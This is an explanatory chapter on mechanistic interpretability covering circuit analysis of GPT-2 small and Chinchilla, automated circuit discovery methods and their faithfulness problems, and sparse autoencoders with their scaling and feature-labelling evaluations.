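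Zhang and colleagues also looked at the model's mistakes, which occur on fewer than 1% of IOI prompts. The circuit agreed with GPT-2 small on 99.3% of the prompts that the model answered correctly, but on only 14.2% of those it got wrong. On the rest of the errors, the circuit gave the correct name. Adding 63 more combinations of head and token position to the circuit raised agreement on errors to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.41 percentage points.

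Many of these errors depended on the object in the sentence. The larger circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. In 107 of them, the researchers restored the correct name by replacing the information from the object's position with information from the word "snack". The three-step account of finding and discarding names gives the object no role. This is a small example of the worry that simplified explanations leave out exceptions, and the average score of 87% did not reveal the omission.

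The three-step account is also an imperfect description of the circuit itself. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the circuit on two kinds of prompt that the three steps should fail to solve. The circuit solved them, and did much better than the full model. According to *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), the components involved vary considerably from prompt to prompt, though prompts with the same format tend to have similar circuits. Wang and colleagues had averaged over these differences.

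### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

Lieberum and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions with four options labelled A to D. Chinchilla has to decide which option is right and then output its letter, and the researchers studied only the second step. Smaller versions of Chinchilla cannot do this step. Those with 1 and 7 billion parameters chose the correct letter 25% and 26% of the time, no better than guessing, while the largest version chose it 68% of the time. Even on artificial questions that required no knowledge, just picking the option that matched a given word, only the largest version beat chance.

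Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,120 heads and 80 MLPs. Patching each of them separately would have taken a lot of compute. But because the residual stream is a sum, researchers can calculate every component's direct contribution to the letter scores from a single run of the model. When these contributions were averaged over 128 questions, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive contributions.

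The team then checked these components with activation patching. They took two questions with different correct letters and copied the activations of all 45 components from the first to the second. The model then usually answered the second question with the first question's letter. This test is easier than the one the IOI circuit faced, because these components act near the end of the computation, after earlier layers have found the answer. Copying their activations therefore copies that result too.

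The researchers used attention patterns to work out what many of the heads were doing. The correct letter heads attend from the last token to the label of the correct option and raise that letter's score. Others attend mostly to one fixed letter, or evenly to all four. In earlier layers, heads called content gatherers attend to the text of the correct option and move information about it to the last token, where the correct letter heads use it in their queries. The researchers did not trace how the content gatherers identify the correct option.

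Several results remained puzzling. The two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects. When the correct letter was B, almost all of the 45 components seemed to count against it.

### What the correct letter heads represent

To find out what information these heads use, Lieberum and colleagues compressed their queries and keys to three dimensions. The heads worked just as well afterwards. In the clearest case, the keys for A, B, C and D formed the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query pointed towards the corner for the correct answer.

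One interpretation was that the corners stand for "first item in the list", "second item" and so on. Ordinary questions cannot test this, because the second option is always B. A head that looks for the second item and a head that looks for the letter B behave identically on them, so the researchers had to change the format:

- Replacing the line breaks with full stops or semicolons, or deleting the introductory sentence, made no significant difference.
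- With random capital letters as labels, such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
- With the numbers 1 to 4 as labels, Chinchilla itself did poorly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing.

The most informative test, which used random letters, suggests that the heads combine general information about list position with something specific to A, B, C and D. The test with numbers provides less evidence about the explanation, since the model could barely do the task, but it does show that the mechanism is narrower than "choose the label of the correct item" would suggest. Lieberum and colleagues described the heads' operation in a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that names such as "item number" were right only to a first approximation.

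Later work on other models supports the broad outline. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) studied models with 3 and 8 billion parameters using probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a chosen property from activations. They shuffled the labels so that an option's position no longer determined its letter. Right after the last option, the probes could detect the winning option's position but not its letter, which became detectable only shortly before the answer. These models therefore seem to choose an option first and attach a letter to it later, so studying mainly the final token, as Lieberum and colleagues did, mostly reveals the later step. But the evidence for the early choice is partly correlational, because patching the probes' directions at that point had almost no effect on the answer.

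*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) also found heads that resemble the content gatherers. They attend to the text of the options, and the information they pass on forms a tetrahedron as well, but its corners represent options rather than labels. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) found that only one to four of the 32 heads in a layer had much effect on the answer letter, and that some of them specialised in particular letters.

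### The two studies compared

| | IOI in GPT-2 small | Multiple choice in Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads in the model | 144 | 5,120 |
| Main components identified | 26 heads | 32 heads and 13 MLPs |
| Part of the process traced | From the repeated name to the answer, leaving out MLPs | Mainly the final steps, from the chosen option to its letter |
| Headline score | 87% of the logit difference | 80% of positive direct contributions |
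| Main failure | Reproduces few of the model's errors | Explains random letter labels only in part |

Chinchilla is about 600 times larger than GPT-2 small, but its study had seven authors and the GPT-2 study had five. The effort did not grow with the model because Lieberum and colleagues, who studied Chinchilla, explained a smaller part of the process. They also needed their software redesigned to handle the larger model. They called the manual work "very labor intensive" and recommended automating as much of it as possible. Even in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues skipped some planned checks for lack of time.

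The 87% measures how well the model still performs its task when most other heads are disabled, while the 80% measures how concentrated the last step is. Neither is a share of the model's overall behaviour, since each task covers a tiny fraction of what the model can do.

Neither circuit transfers unchanged to other models. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of heads that reliably switches the IOI answer when their activations are replaced with those from another prompt. The set contained three heads in GPT-2 small, but two in each of five models that had the same architecture and differed from one another only in their training seed. All six models were at least 98.9% accurate. Researchers would therefore need to recheck a catalogue of circuits even when moving between models of the same size. Wang and colleagues had already seen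 signs of such differences in GPT-2 medium, where some of the heads that directly affect the answer do not attend to the two names.

### A limit of size, method or task

The techniques still worked on Chinchilla, where 45 of about 5,200 components accounted for most of the direct effect. That was few enough to examine, so size was not the main obstacle. A later study by He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, so locating the important heads is feasible well beyond GPT-2 small. Despite the difference in scale, the IOI circuit and the Chinchilla account both work well on average and break down in unusual cases.

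Size still made the analysis harder. The information about which letter stands at each label came from a diffuse set of MLPs that differed between correct letter heads, and Lieberum and colleagues did not pursue it. They also had no smaller Chinchilla model to practise on, though that was probably due to training, since they suspected that multiple-choice questions were rare in the training data.

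The evidence that the method itself is limited is stronger. Patching and attention patterns show where information travels better than they show what the information is, and the Chinchilla account fell short on the second. Patching also detects only what differs between the two prompts. The choice of components adds to the difficulty. Lieberum and colleagues treated each MLP as a single unit, even though it contains many neurons, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that attention heads, like neurons, can be polysemantic. A head with several jobs will not have one neat description, however carefully someone studies it.

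The tasks probably made the results look better than they would on other tasks. Both have one-token answers and an obvious algorithm, and both teams used prompts that the model handles well. Success under these conditions is weak evidence that manual circuit analysis would work on open-ended writing or long chains of reasoning. MMLU's labels are also fixed, so the researchers could not distinguish a letter from its position in the list until they changed the labels.

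Because the studies differ in both task and model size, comparing them cannot fully separate these causes. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by studying one task, IOI, in six models ranging from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-3.1. It looks for small sets of directions in activation space instead of individual heads, and intervening on these directions reversed the answer in every model. This suggests that a different choice of parts can work across model sizes where lists of heads do not. However, the directions only show where the models represent the answer, not how they compute it.

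## Automated search for circuits

Much of the work behind the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit consisted of patching one connection at a time, running the model and noting the change. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), an algorithm that automates this step. Newer methods do the same job with far less computation.

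### How ACDC works

ACDC represents the model as a graph whose nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input and the output. Every component adds its result to the residual stream, so it can directly affect every later component, and each of these connections is an edge. GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges if each head is split into its query, key and value.

A researcher supplies prompts that show the behaviour, contrast prompts that do not, and a threshold τ. The algorithm then works backwards from the output:

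1. Run the model on the contrast prompts and save all the activations.
2. Take the next edge, and replace what it carries with the saved value from the contrast prompt. Leave all earlier deletions in place.
3. Run the model and measure how far its output has moved from that of the full model.
4. Delete the edge permanently if this distance has grown by less than τ. Otherwise, restore it.
5. Repeat until every edge has had its test.

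The distance is usually the KL divergence, D, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. An edge goes if

D(full model, graph without the edge) − D(full model, current graph) < τ

A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. Each test compares the new graph with the current one rather than with the full model, so small losses can add up.

ACDC needs one run per edge, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. Chinchilla would have more than 13 million edges even without splitting the heads.

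Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the IOI task with unsplit heads and 50 prompts from a single template, which took 8 minutes on one GPU. ACDC kept nine heads, which were enough to do the task and all belong to the 26-head circuit that researchers had found by hand. But it missed the negative name movers, which lower the score of the right answer. A much lower threshold recovered them, along with many heads that the original study had not reported. ACDC did better on the "greater-than" task, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. Earlier researchers had already found all 68 of the edges it kept by hand.

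ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. Conmy and colleagues scored how well it separated the edges of the published circuits from all other edges, with 1 as a perfect score. It scored 0.87 on IOI and 0.85 on greater-than when it used KL divergence, but only 0.59 and 0.46 when it used the measures the original researchers had chosen for those tasks.

### Replacing thousands of runs with three passes

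Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimate the effect of every edge at once. Let e₀ be what an edge carries on the original prompt and e₁ what it carries on the contrast prompt. L(e) is the model's score on the task, such as the logit difference, when the edge carries e and the rest of the model runs on the original prompt. Patching measures L(e₁) − L(e₀) directly. A first-order approximation instead assumes that L changes along a straight line, with the slope it has at e₀:

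L(e₁) − L(e₀) ≈ (e₁ − e₀) · ∂L/∂e

Edge attribution patching (EAP) computes the right-hand side for every edge and keeps the edges for which its absolute value is largest. One forward pass on the original prompt gives all the e₀ values, and another on the contrast prompt gives all the e₁ values. One backward pass, which is also how gradients are computed during training, gives the slopes. All edges into the same input have the same slope, because a component's input is the sum of what its incoming edges carry.

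In an invented example, components A, B and C each send one number to two later components, P and Q, which makes six edges. P and Q each add up their inputs, giving p and q, and the task score is L = p² + 4q. On the original prompt, A sends 3, B sends 1 and C sends 0, so p and q are both 4. On the contrast prompt, A sends 0, B sends 1 and C sends 1. The backward pass gives a slope of 2p = 8 for every edge into P and 4 for every edge into Q.

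| Edge | Change in what it carries | Slope | EAP estimate | True effect of patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to P | −3 | 8 | −24 | −15 |
| A to Q | −3 | 4 | −12 | −12 |
| B to P | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| B to Q | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| C to P | +1 | 8 | +8 | +9 |
| C to Q | +1 | 4 | +4 | +4 |

Filling in the last column takes a separate run for each edge. The estimates take three passes in total, and would still take three for 32,923 edges. They are exact for Q, where the score follows a straight line. For P, the score follows a curve, and the error is largest where the change is largest.

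Errors of this kind are common in real models. Syed and colleagues compared estimated and true effects in a four-layer model that fills in variable names in Python documentation. The correlation was weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates tended to be about twice the true effects. EAP also fails completely with KL divergence, which is at its minimum of zero before any patching, so every slope is zero.

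Even so, EAP matched the hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. A rough ranking can evidently be enough to separate important edges from unimportant ones. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain. A variant called EAP-IG uses slopes from several points between the two prompts instead of one. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, reports that EAP-IG finds more faithful circuits.

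### InterpBench: models with known circuits

Hand-found circuits are an unreliable standard for testing automated methods, because the people who found them may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore built 86 small transformers whose circuits are known in advance. Most are based on short programs that the Tracr compiler turns into transformers. Most weights in Tracr's transformers are zero, which is unrealistic, so they trained new networks to use the same circuits. During training, they swapped activations between inputs and penalised the new network if it responded differently from the compiled one. They also penalised it if swapping activations outside the circuit changed its output.

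On the 16 models in the main comparison, ACDC and EAP-IG recovered the circuits about equally well. Plain EAP did poorly, which reverses the earlier result. Gupta and colleagues suggest that their training method left these models with very small gradients. Each model has only one circuit, whereas a language model has many, so a good score on InterpBench is weak evidence that a method will work on large models. A bad score is stronger evidence, because a method that fails on these simple networks is unlikely to work on harder ones.

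### Searching without patching

Information flow routes, a method from Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, needs a single forward pass and no contrast prompts. It starts from the vector that produces the prediction. That vector is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model, and the method gives each contribution z a weight according to how close it is to the sum y:

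closeness = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

Here ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. The method divides each contribution's closeness by the total for all contributions to get its share. It keeps the contributions whose share is above a threshold, then repeats the calculation for the vectors they came from.

Ferrando and Voita's method took 5 seconds on IOI. The "about 100 times faster" figure is only a rough comparison, because they took ACDC's time of 8 minutes from Conmy and colleagues instead of rerunning it. The routes contained most of the known IOI heads, but also heads that are active on almost any text. *The Same But Different* (2024), which applied the method to multilingual models, also reports that it tends to find larger circuits with more generic parts. Ferrando and Voita could remove the generic heads by subtracting the routes for contrast prompts, but then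 researchers again have to write those prompts. A large contribution to a sum also may not affect the answer, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

CircuitLasso, from Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, uses statistics instead. It records activations on many inputs and tries to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. Its linear version chooses a matrix of coefficients, A, that minimises

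‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁

X holds the recorded activations. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large coefficients, which pushes the weak ones to zero. Each coefficient that remains nonzero becomes an edge from the earlier component to the later one.

Yin and colleagues tested it on 17 InterpBench tasks, counting how many edges differed from the true circuit:

| Method | Mean number of wrong edges | Mean time per task |
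|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16 seconds |
| CircuitLasso, non-linear | 2.84 | about 60 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 34 seconds |

The linear version is about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times faster. About four fifths of its errors are missing edges. It finds correlations, which may not be causal. In GPT-2 small, it linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to one for hunger and thirst. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suspect that the two simply occur together in the training data.

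### When the score ranks circuits wrongly

Faster search is useful only if the score guiding it ranks better circuits higher. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether faithfulness scores do this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, using pairs of equal-sized circuits. On 100 prompts, they measured faithfulness by how close each circuit's output was to the full model's, using KL divergence. On 100 other prompts, they counted how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model, even when that answer was wrong. For the greater-than task, they counted valid answers instead. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on the second set.

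The first test involved no search. It used pairs of circuits made by swapping random parts of known circuits for parts outside them. On four tasks in ordinary language models, the score misranked 4% to 8% of these pairs when the signals from outside the circuit came from other prompts. It misranked 53% of the pairs on the greater-than task when those signals were replaced with zeros.

Geng and colleagues then ran four search methods 30 times per task and compared circuits that the same method had found. One of the four, Edge-SP, learns which edges to keep by gradient descent. These are the shares of misranked pairs on the same four tasks, by what replaced the signals from outside the circuit:

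| Search method | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |

In the misranked pairs in the first column, the circuit with the better score did worse by only one or two percentage points on average. Some of these reversals may be noise, and choosing the wrong circuit would usually make little difference. Zeros can lead to larger losses, which averaged almost 12 points for Edge-SP. The test also covers only behaviour and, as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can give the same answers as the model without using the same mechanism.

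The team attributes the misranking to the replacement of signals outside a circuit, which changes the inputs to the parts inside it. Those parts then work under conditions that never arise in the intact model, and circuits that happen to tolerate those conditions score higher. The team tested this by restoring some of the original signals in 100 misranked pairs, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. In 96 pairs, at least one combination corrected the ranking, including on new prompts. This is good evidence that the replaced signals contribute to the problem, but it does not show that they cause 96% of all misrankings, because the team had chosen pairs with clear and persistent errors.

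These results matter for the bitter-lesson argument because adding computation to a circuit search only finds circuits with better scores. If the score is wrong in a fifth of close comparisons, extra search will improve the circuits themselves less and less.

### Proofs and confidence intervals

One response is to prove that a circuit matches the model instead of testing it on samples. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verifiers, which are programs that can prove a statement about a neural network for every input in a continuous range. The method joins the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input, and the verifier checks that their outputs never differ by more than a set tolerance. A second kind of proof lets the replaced signals take any value that inputs in the range could produce. This addresses part of the problem Geng and colleagues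 found, because the circuit has to match the model under a whole range of replacements.

Hadad and colleagues also show why deleting one part at a time can leave a circuit too large. Suppose the correct output is x₂, and a circuit has three parts that compute x₂, x₁ and x₁ again. The circuit combines their outputs with exclusive-or, an operation in which two copies of the same value cancel out. Removing any single part gives wrong answers, so a search that tests one deletion at a time stops there, even though removing both copies of x₁ would leave a smaller circuit that is still correct.

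In experiments on image models that are standard in verification research, tiny changes to the input were enough to make circuits from ordinary sampling-based methods unfaithful, while the new circuits came with proofs of faithfulness. Verification takes a lot of computation, and a search may need a separate proof for every deletion it considers. Nobody has yet shown that verification works for circuits in large language models.

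*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a weaker guarantee that takes less computation. Researchers first state which inputs and interventions their claim covers, then report a confidence interval for the average score. The interval remains valid even if they keep checking the results and stop when they look good, which would invalidate an ordinary interval. Researchers can also concentrate their tests on likely failures, provided that they reweight the results afterwards.

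For a fixed number of tests, n, of a score between 0 and 1, the simplest formula is

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

where ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance of being wrong. At 95% confidence, a margin of five percentage points takes 738 tests, and a margin of one point takes more than 18,000. Comparing two circuits on the same prompts can take fewer, as can methods that adjust to how much the scores vary. When Asiaee applied the intervals to IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, some apparent differences between methods turned out to have no statistical support. Such intervals would help to separate real misrankings from noise, but they cannot repair a faithfulness score that measures the wrong thing. A precise estimate of a misleading score is still misleading.

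### The work that people still do

ACDC automates only the search step of circuit analysis as Conmy and colleagues describe it. Before the search, researchers choose a behaviour, prompts and a measure of success, and decide how finely to divide the model. After the search, they explain the circuit's parts.

Writing contrast prompts takes judgement. The original greater-than study used contrast prompts with a starting year ending in "01", which seems to remove the need to compare numbers. Ferrando and Voita found that the heads for the task were just as active on these prompts, because the model still has to avoid "00". When the starting year ended in "00", the same heads became less important. A search that relies on the first contrast could miss these heads, however much computation it uses.

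Dividing the model too coarsely can also hide part of a circuit. In the model that completes Python documentation, one attention head does different jobs at two positions in the text. Researchers who studied the model by hand noticed this because they looked at each position separately. ACDC treated the head as a single unit to save time, so its output could not distinguish the two jobs.

Explaining the parts is the least automated step. Yin and colleagues used CircuitLasso to find the learned features that a model with 9 billion parameters relied on to guess people's professions from short biographies. This took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for a method based on interventions. People then had to pick out the features related to gender, and neither figure includes that time. The agent that Haklay and colleagues built suggests that this step could be automated too.

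## Sparse autoencoders: learning features with more compute

Automated circuit search still depends on how researchers divide up the model, and the obvious units, heads and neurons, often serve several functions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns its units, a large dictionary of features, from the activations at one place in the model. If the superposition hypothesis is right, an SAE could find the feature directions that nobody knows in advance.

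### How an SAE works

An SAE has two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of strengths z, one for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results, giving a reconstruction x̂. In the standard version, as Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the two steps are

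z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

The columns of W_dec are the feature directions, and b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, discourages using many features at once, and λ sets how strongly. The directions usually have a fixed length. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, an SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every direction, without using fewer features.

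Gao and colleagues replaced the penalty by keeping only the k largest strengths and setting the others to zero. Their top-k SAE is trained only to minimise the reconstruction error.

Suppose an autoencoder has a dictionary of four features and receives an activation of three numbers, x = (3.4, 3.7, 1). To keep the arithmetic simple, the offsets are zero and the encoder uses the same weights as the decoder. Each feature's score is then the dot product of x and that feature's direction.

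| Feature | Direction | Score | Strength with ReLU | Strength with top-k, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | (−1, 0, 0) | −3.4 | 0 | 0 |

With ReLU, features A, B and C rebuild the activation exactly. If λ is 1, the loss is an error of 0 plus a penalty of 6.5, or 6.5. Dropping C changes the reconstruction to (3, 4, 1), which raises the error to 0.25 but lowers the penalty to 6, so the loss falls to 6.25. Training therefore favours leaving C out, which the top-k rule does directly.

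The L1 penalty also has an unwanted effect, which researchers call shrinkage. Lowering A from 5 to 4.5 adds another 0.25 to the error but reduces the penalty by 0.5, so the loss falls again, to 6, even though the reconstruction is worse. Top-k SAEs avoid shrinkage because they do not penalise strength.

### An answer to the bitter-lesson critique

Researchers train an SAE on unlabelled activations, and gradient descent finds the dictionary. They do not choose a behaviour, write contrast prompts or guess which concepts the model represents. To get more features, they can train a larger dictionary on more activations, whereas probes may need a new set of labelled examples for every concept. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) uses the training loss as a proxy for dictionary quality to plan larger runs, as developers do for language models.

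Sparse autoencoders fit much of Sutton's description of a method that benefits from computation, but the score that training optimises does not measure understanding.

### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tested the method at the AI company Anthropic on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations. One feature responded specifically to Arabic script, which no single neuron did. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. Setting the feature to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text.

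The Arabic feature was an easy case, so one member of the team also rated a random selection of features and neurons without knowing which were which. The team regarded a rating above 8 as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the rater could not guess what the typical neuron represented. When the team trained an SAE on a copy of the model with shuffled weights, most of the features that responded to more than one token made little sense. The readable features therefore depend on what the model has learned, not only on patterns in the text.

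Seven months later, Templeton and colleagues reported dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Some features were fairly abstract. One feature described in *Scaling Monosemanticity* responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages and to division by zero, but not to the same misspelling in English prose. When the researchers set this feature to a high value, the model produced an error message for code that had no error.

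Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, then trained a dictionary of 16 million features on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activations.

| | One-layer model | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | MLP neurons | Residual stream, middle layer | Residual stream, five sixths of the way through |
| Features in the dictionary | 512 to 131,072 | 1, 4 and 34 million | 16 million |
| Dead features (silent throughout a sample of at least 10 million tokens) | 4% of 4,096 | 2%, 35% and 65% | 7% |
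| Quality of the reconstruction | Keeps 79% of the MLP's benefit with 4,096 features, 94.5% with 131,072 | Explains at least 65% of the variance | Gives the loss of a model trained with 10% of the compute |

The last row contains three different measures, so it can't be used to rank the dictionaries. For the one-layer model, the baseline is deleting the MLP. Gao and colleagues argue that deletion is too easy a baseline for the residual stream, because it does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well by comparison. Measured against deletion, their SAE recovers 98.2% of GPT-4's performance. But when they replaced the real activations with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. This result supports the sceptics' argument in the 2023 debate that a score of about 98% could hide a large loss of capability.

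### What the scaling laws predict

For Claude 3 Sonnet, the training loss fell approximately as a power law in compute, provided that Templeton and colleagues chose the best dictionary size and length of training for each budget. The compute needed is proportional to the number of features multiplied by the number of training steps. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for how the final error depends on the number of features, n, and the number active at once, k. With k = 32, it works out as

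error ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

An SAE that always predicted the average activation would have an error of 1. The formula gives an error of 0.36 for a million features and 0.30 for 16 million. A billion features, far more than anyone in these studies trained, would reduce it to 0.25. Each tenfold increase in the dictionary size n reduces the first term by 31%, but the second term stays at 0.20. A larger k lowers the second term but leaves more features to read for each token.

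Rare concepts also need very large dictionaries. Templeton and colleagues found that a concept's chance of having its own feature depended on how often it occurred in the training text. They would expect to need about a billion working features to capture a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. The missing boroughs may still be recoverable from combinations of broader features. The team thought that finding every feature in every layer would take much more compute than training the model had, and called for far more efficient algorithms. Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. More compute therefore lets SAEs learn more features, but a complete dictionary requires more of it as models grow.

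A lower error does not guarantee a better explanation either. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct each activation perfectly with one active feature by giving every activation its own direction. Such a dictionary would not show how activations are related. Templeton and colleagues had a milder version of this problem with another sparsity penalty, which improved their measures but made the features harder to interpret.

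### Labelling features with language models

An SAE produces directions, which have no names. Nobody can read examples for 34 million of them, so researchers use language models to write the labels. The usual procedure has three steps:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Show some of these examples to a language model and ask for a short description.
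3. Give a language model the description and new text, without the activations, and test what it can predict.

The third step turns a label into a number. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) compare four ways of doing this:

| Score | Task for the language model | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict the feature's strength on every token | Predictions correlate with the real strengths |
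| Detection | Pick out the texts that activate the feature | Active texts rank above inactive ones |
| Fuzzing | Judge whether marked tokens fit the label | Correctly marked tokens rank above wrongly marked ones |
| Purity | Judge how well each text matches the label | The feature is strongest on the matching texts |

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) illustrates fuzzing with a feature for American football positions, specifically the tight end. Marking "tight end" is correct, while marking "about" and "men" in a sentence about coaches is wrong.

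Early results were encouraging. Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude label features and neurons, then use the labels to guess which tokens each one makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

Labels can score well and still be too broad. Gao and colleagues discuss a feature that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" earns a high simulation score because it covers all the active examples, although it also covers many inactive ones. Overly broad labels matter more in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific. One remedy is to include harder negative examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses texts on which the labelled feature is inactive but a similar one is active, and has two language models test each other's labels. In *DLM-Scope*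 (2026), a single model both writes and tests the labels, so errors in how it interprets its own wording could go unnoticed.

The scores are also unstable. Van der Ben and colleagues varied the text, the random sample of examples, the labelling model and the wording of the labels, and compared the effects with those of changing the SAE's design. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable of the four scores, and fuzzing was unreliable under every change. On most scores, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance. Average scores changed much less, so they are safer to use than rankings of individual features. But the differences between SAE designs were mostly small, and which design did better depended on the score.

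A scorer can pass some test sets without reading the label. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. The active examples are short snippets, usually centred on the token where the feature is strongest. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and incorrect items) of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the website's code, and the rule would score 0.880 if the marks on the inactive examples were placed randomly.

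The language models probably did not use this shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But because the shortcut exists, a high score on such a test is weak evidence for a label. Chen therefore ran simulation tests on ordinary text cut at random points. Across 49 features, the correlation between predicted and real strengths was 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The labels contain information about the features but leave most of the variation in activity unpredicted.

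Other researchers have tried to label features with less reliance on examples of text that activates them. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses the weights to label the features of transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a layer's computation. It looks for tokens with unusually strong connections to a feature, then runs the model to check that these tokens activate it. This matches or beats the usual procedure for features that respond to particular tokens, but features that depend on context need a separate method. *SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to produce a label from a feature's direction. The trained model can label features that were absent from its training, including some from other dictionaries, so labelling is becoming a task that compute can improve.

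### Failures that larger dictionaries have not removed

Gao and colleagues did not expect the floor on reconstruction error in their scaling law. They suggest that activations may contain unstructured noise, which no dictionary can compress, or structure that an SAE does not capture. Curved structure is one possibility. Suppose a model represents some quantity as a position on a circle, and an SAE may use only one feature at a time. Eight evenly spaced directions leave up to 15% of the activation's squared length unexplained, and sixteen leave up to 4%. The SAE can keep lowering its error by adding directions around the circle, but a researcher would see many separate features instead of the circle they approximate.

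*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) examines whether real SAEs could waste capacity in this way. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) adds evidence from 844 SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Error varied sharply between layers, which the paper links to the shape of the activations. There is less evidence about the floor itself, because only six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate it. Those estimates were consistent with curvature as a cause.

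A feature in a small dictionary often becomes several in a larger one, which is called **feature splitting**. Claude 3 Sonnet's "San Francisco" feature became two features in the 4-million dictionary and eleven in the largest. Splitting can reveal something real. In the one-layer model, a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three. One responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The third looked arbitrary until Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. They suggest that small dictionaries summarise a model and large ones add detail. If so, researchers don't need to find the correct size, but a claim such as "the model has a feature for San Francisco" depends on which dictionary they trained.

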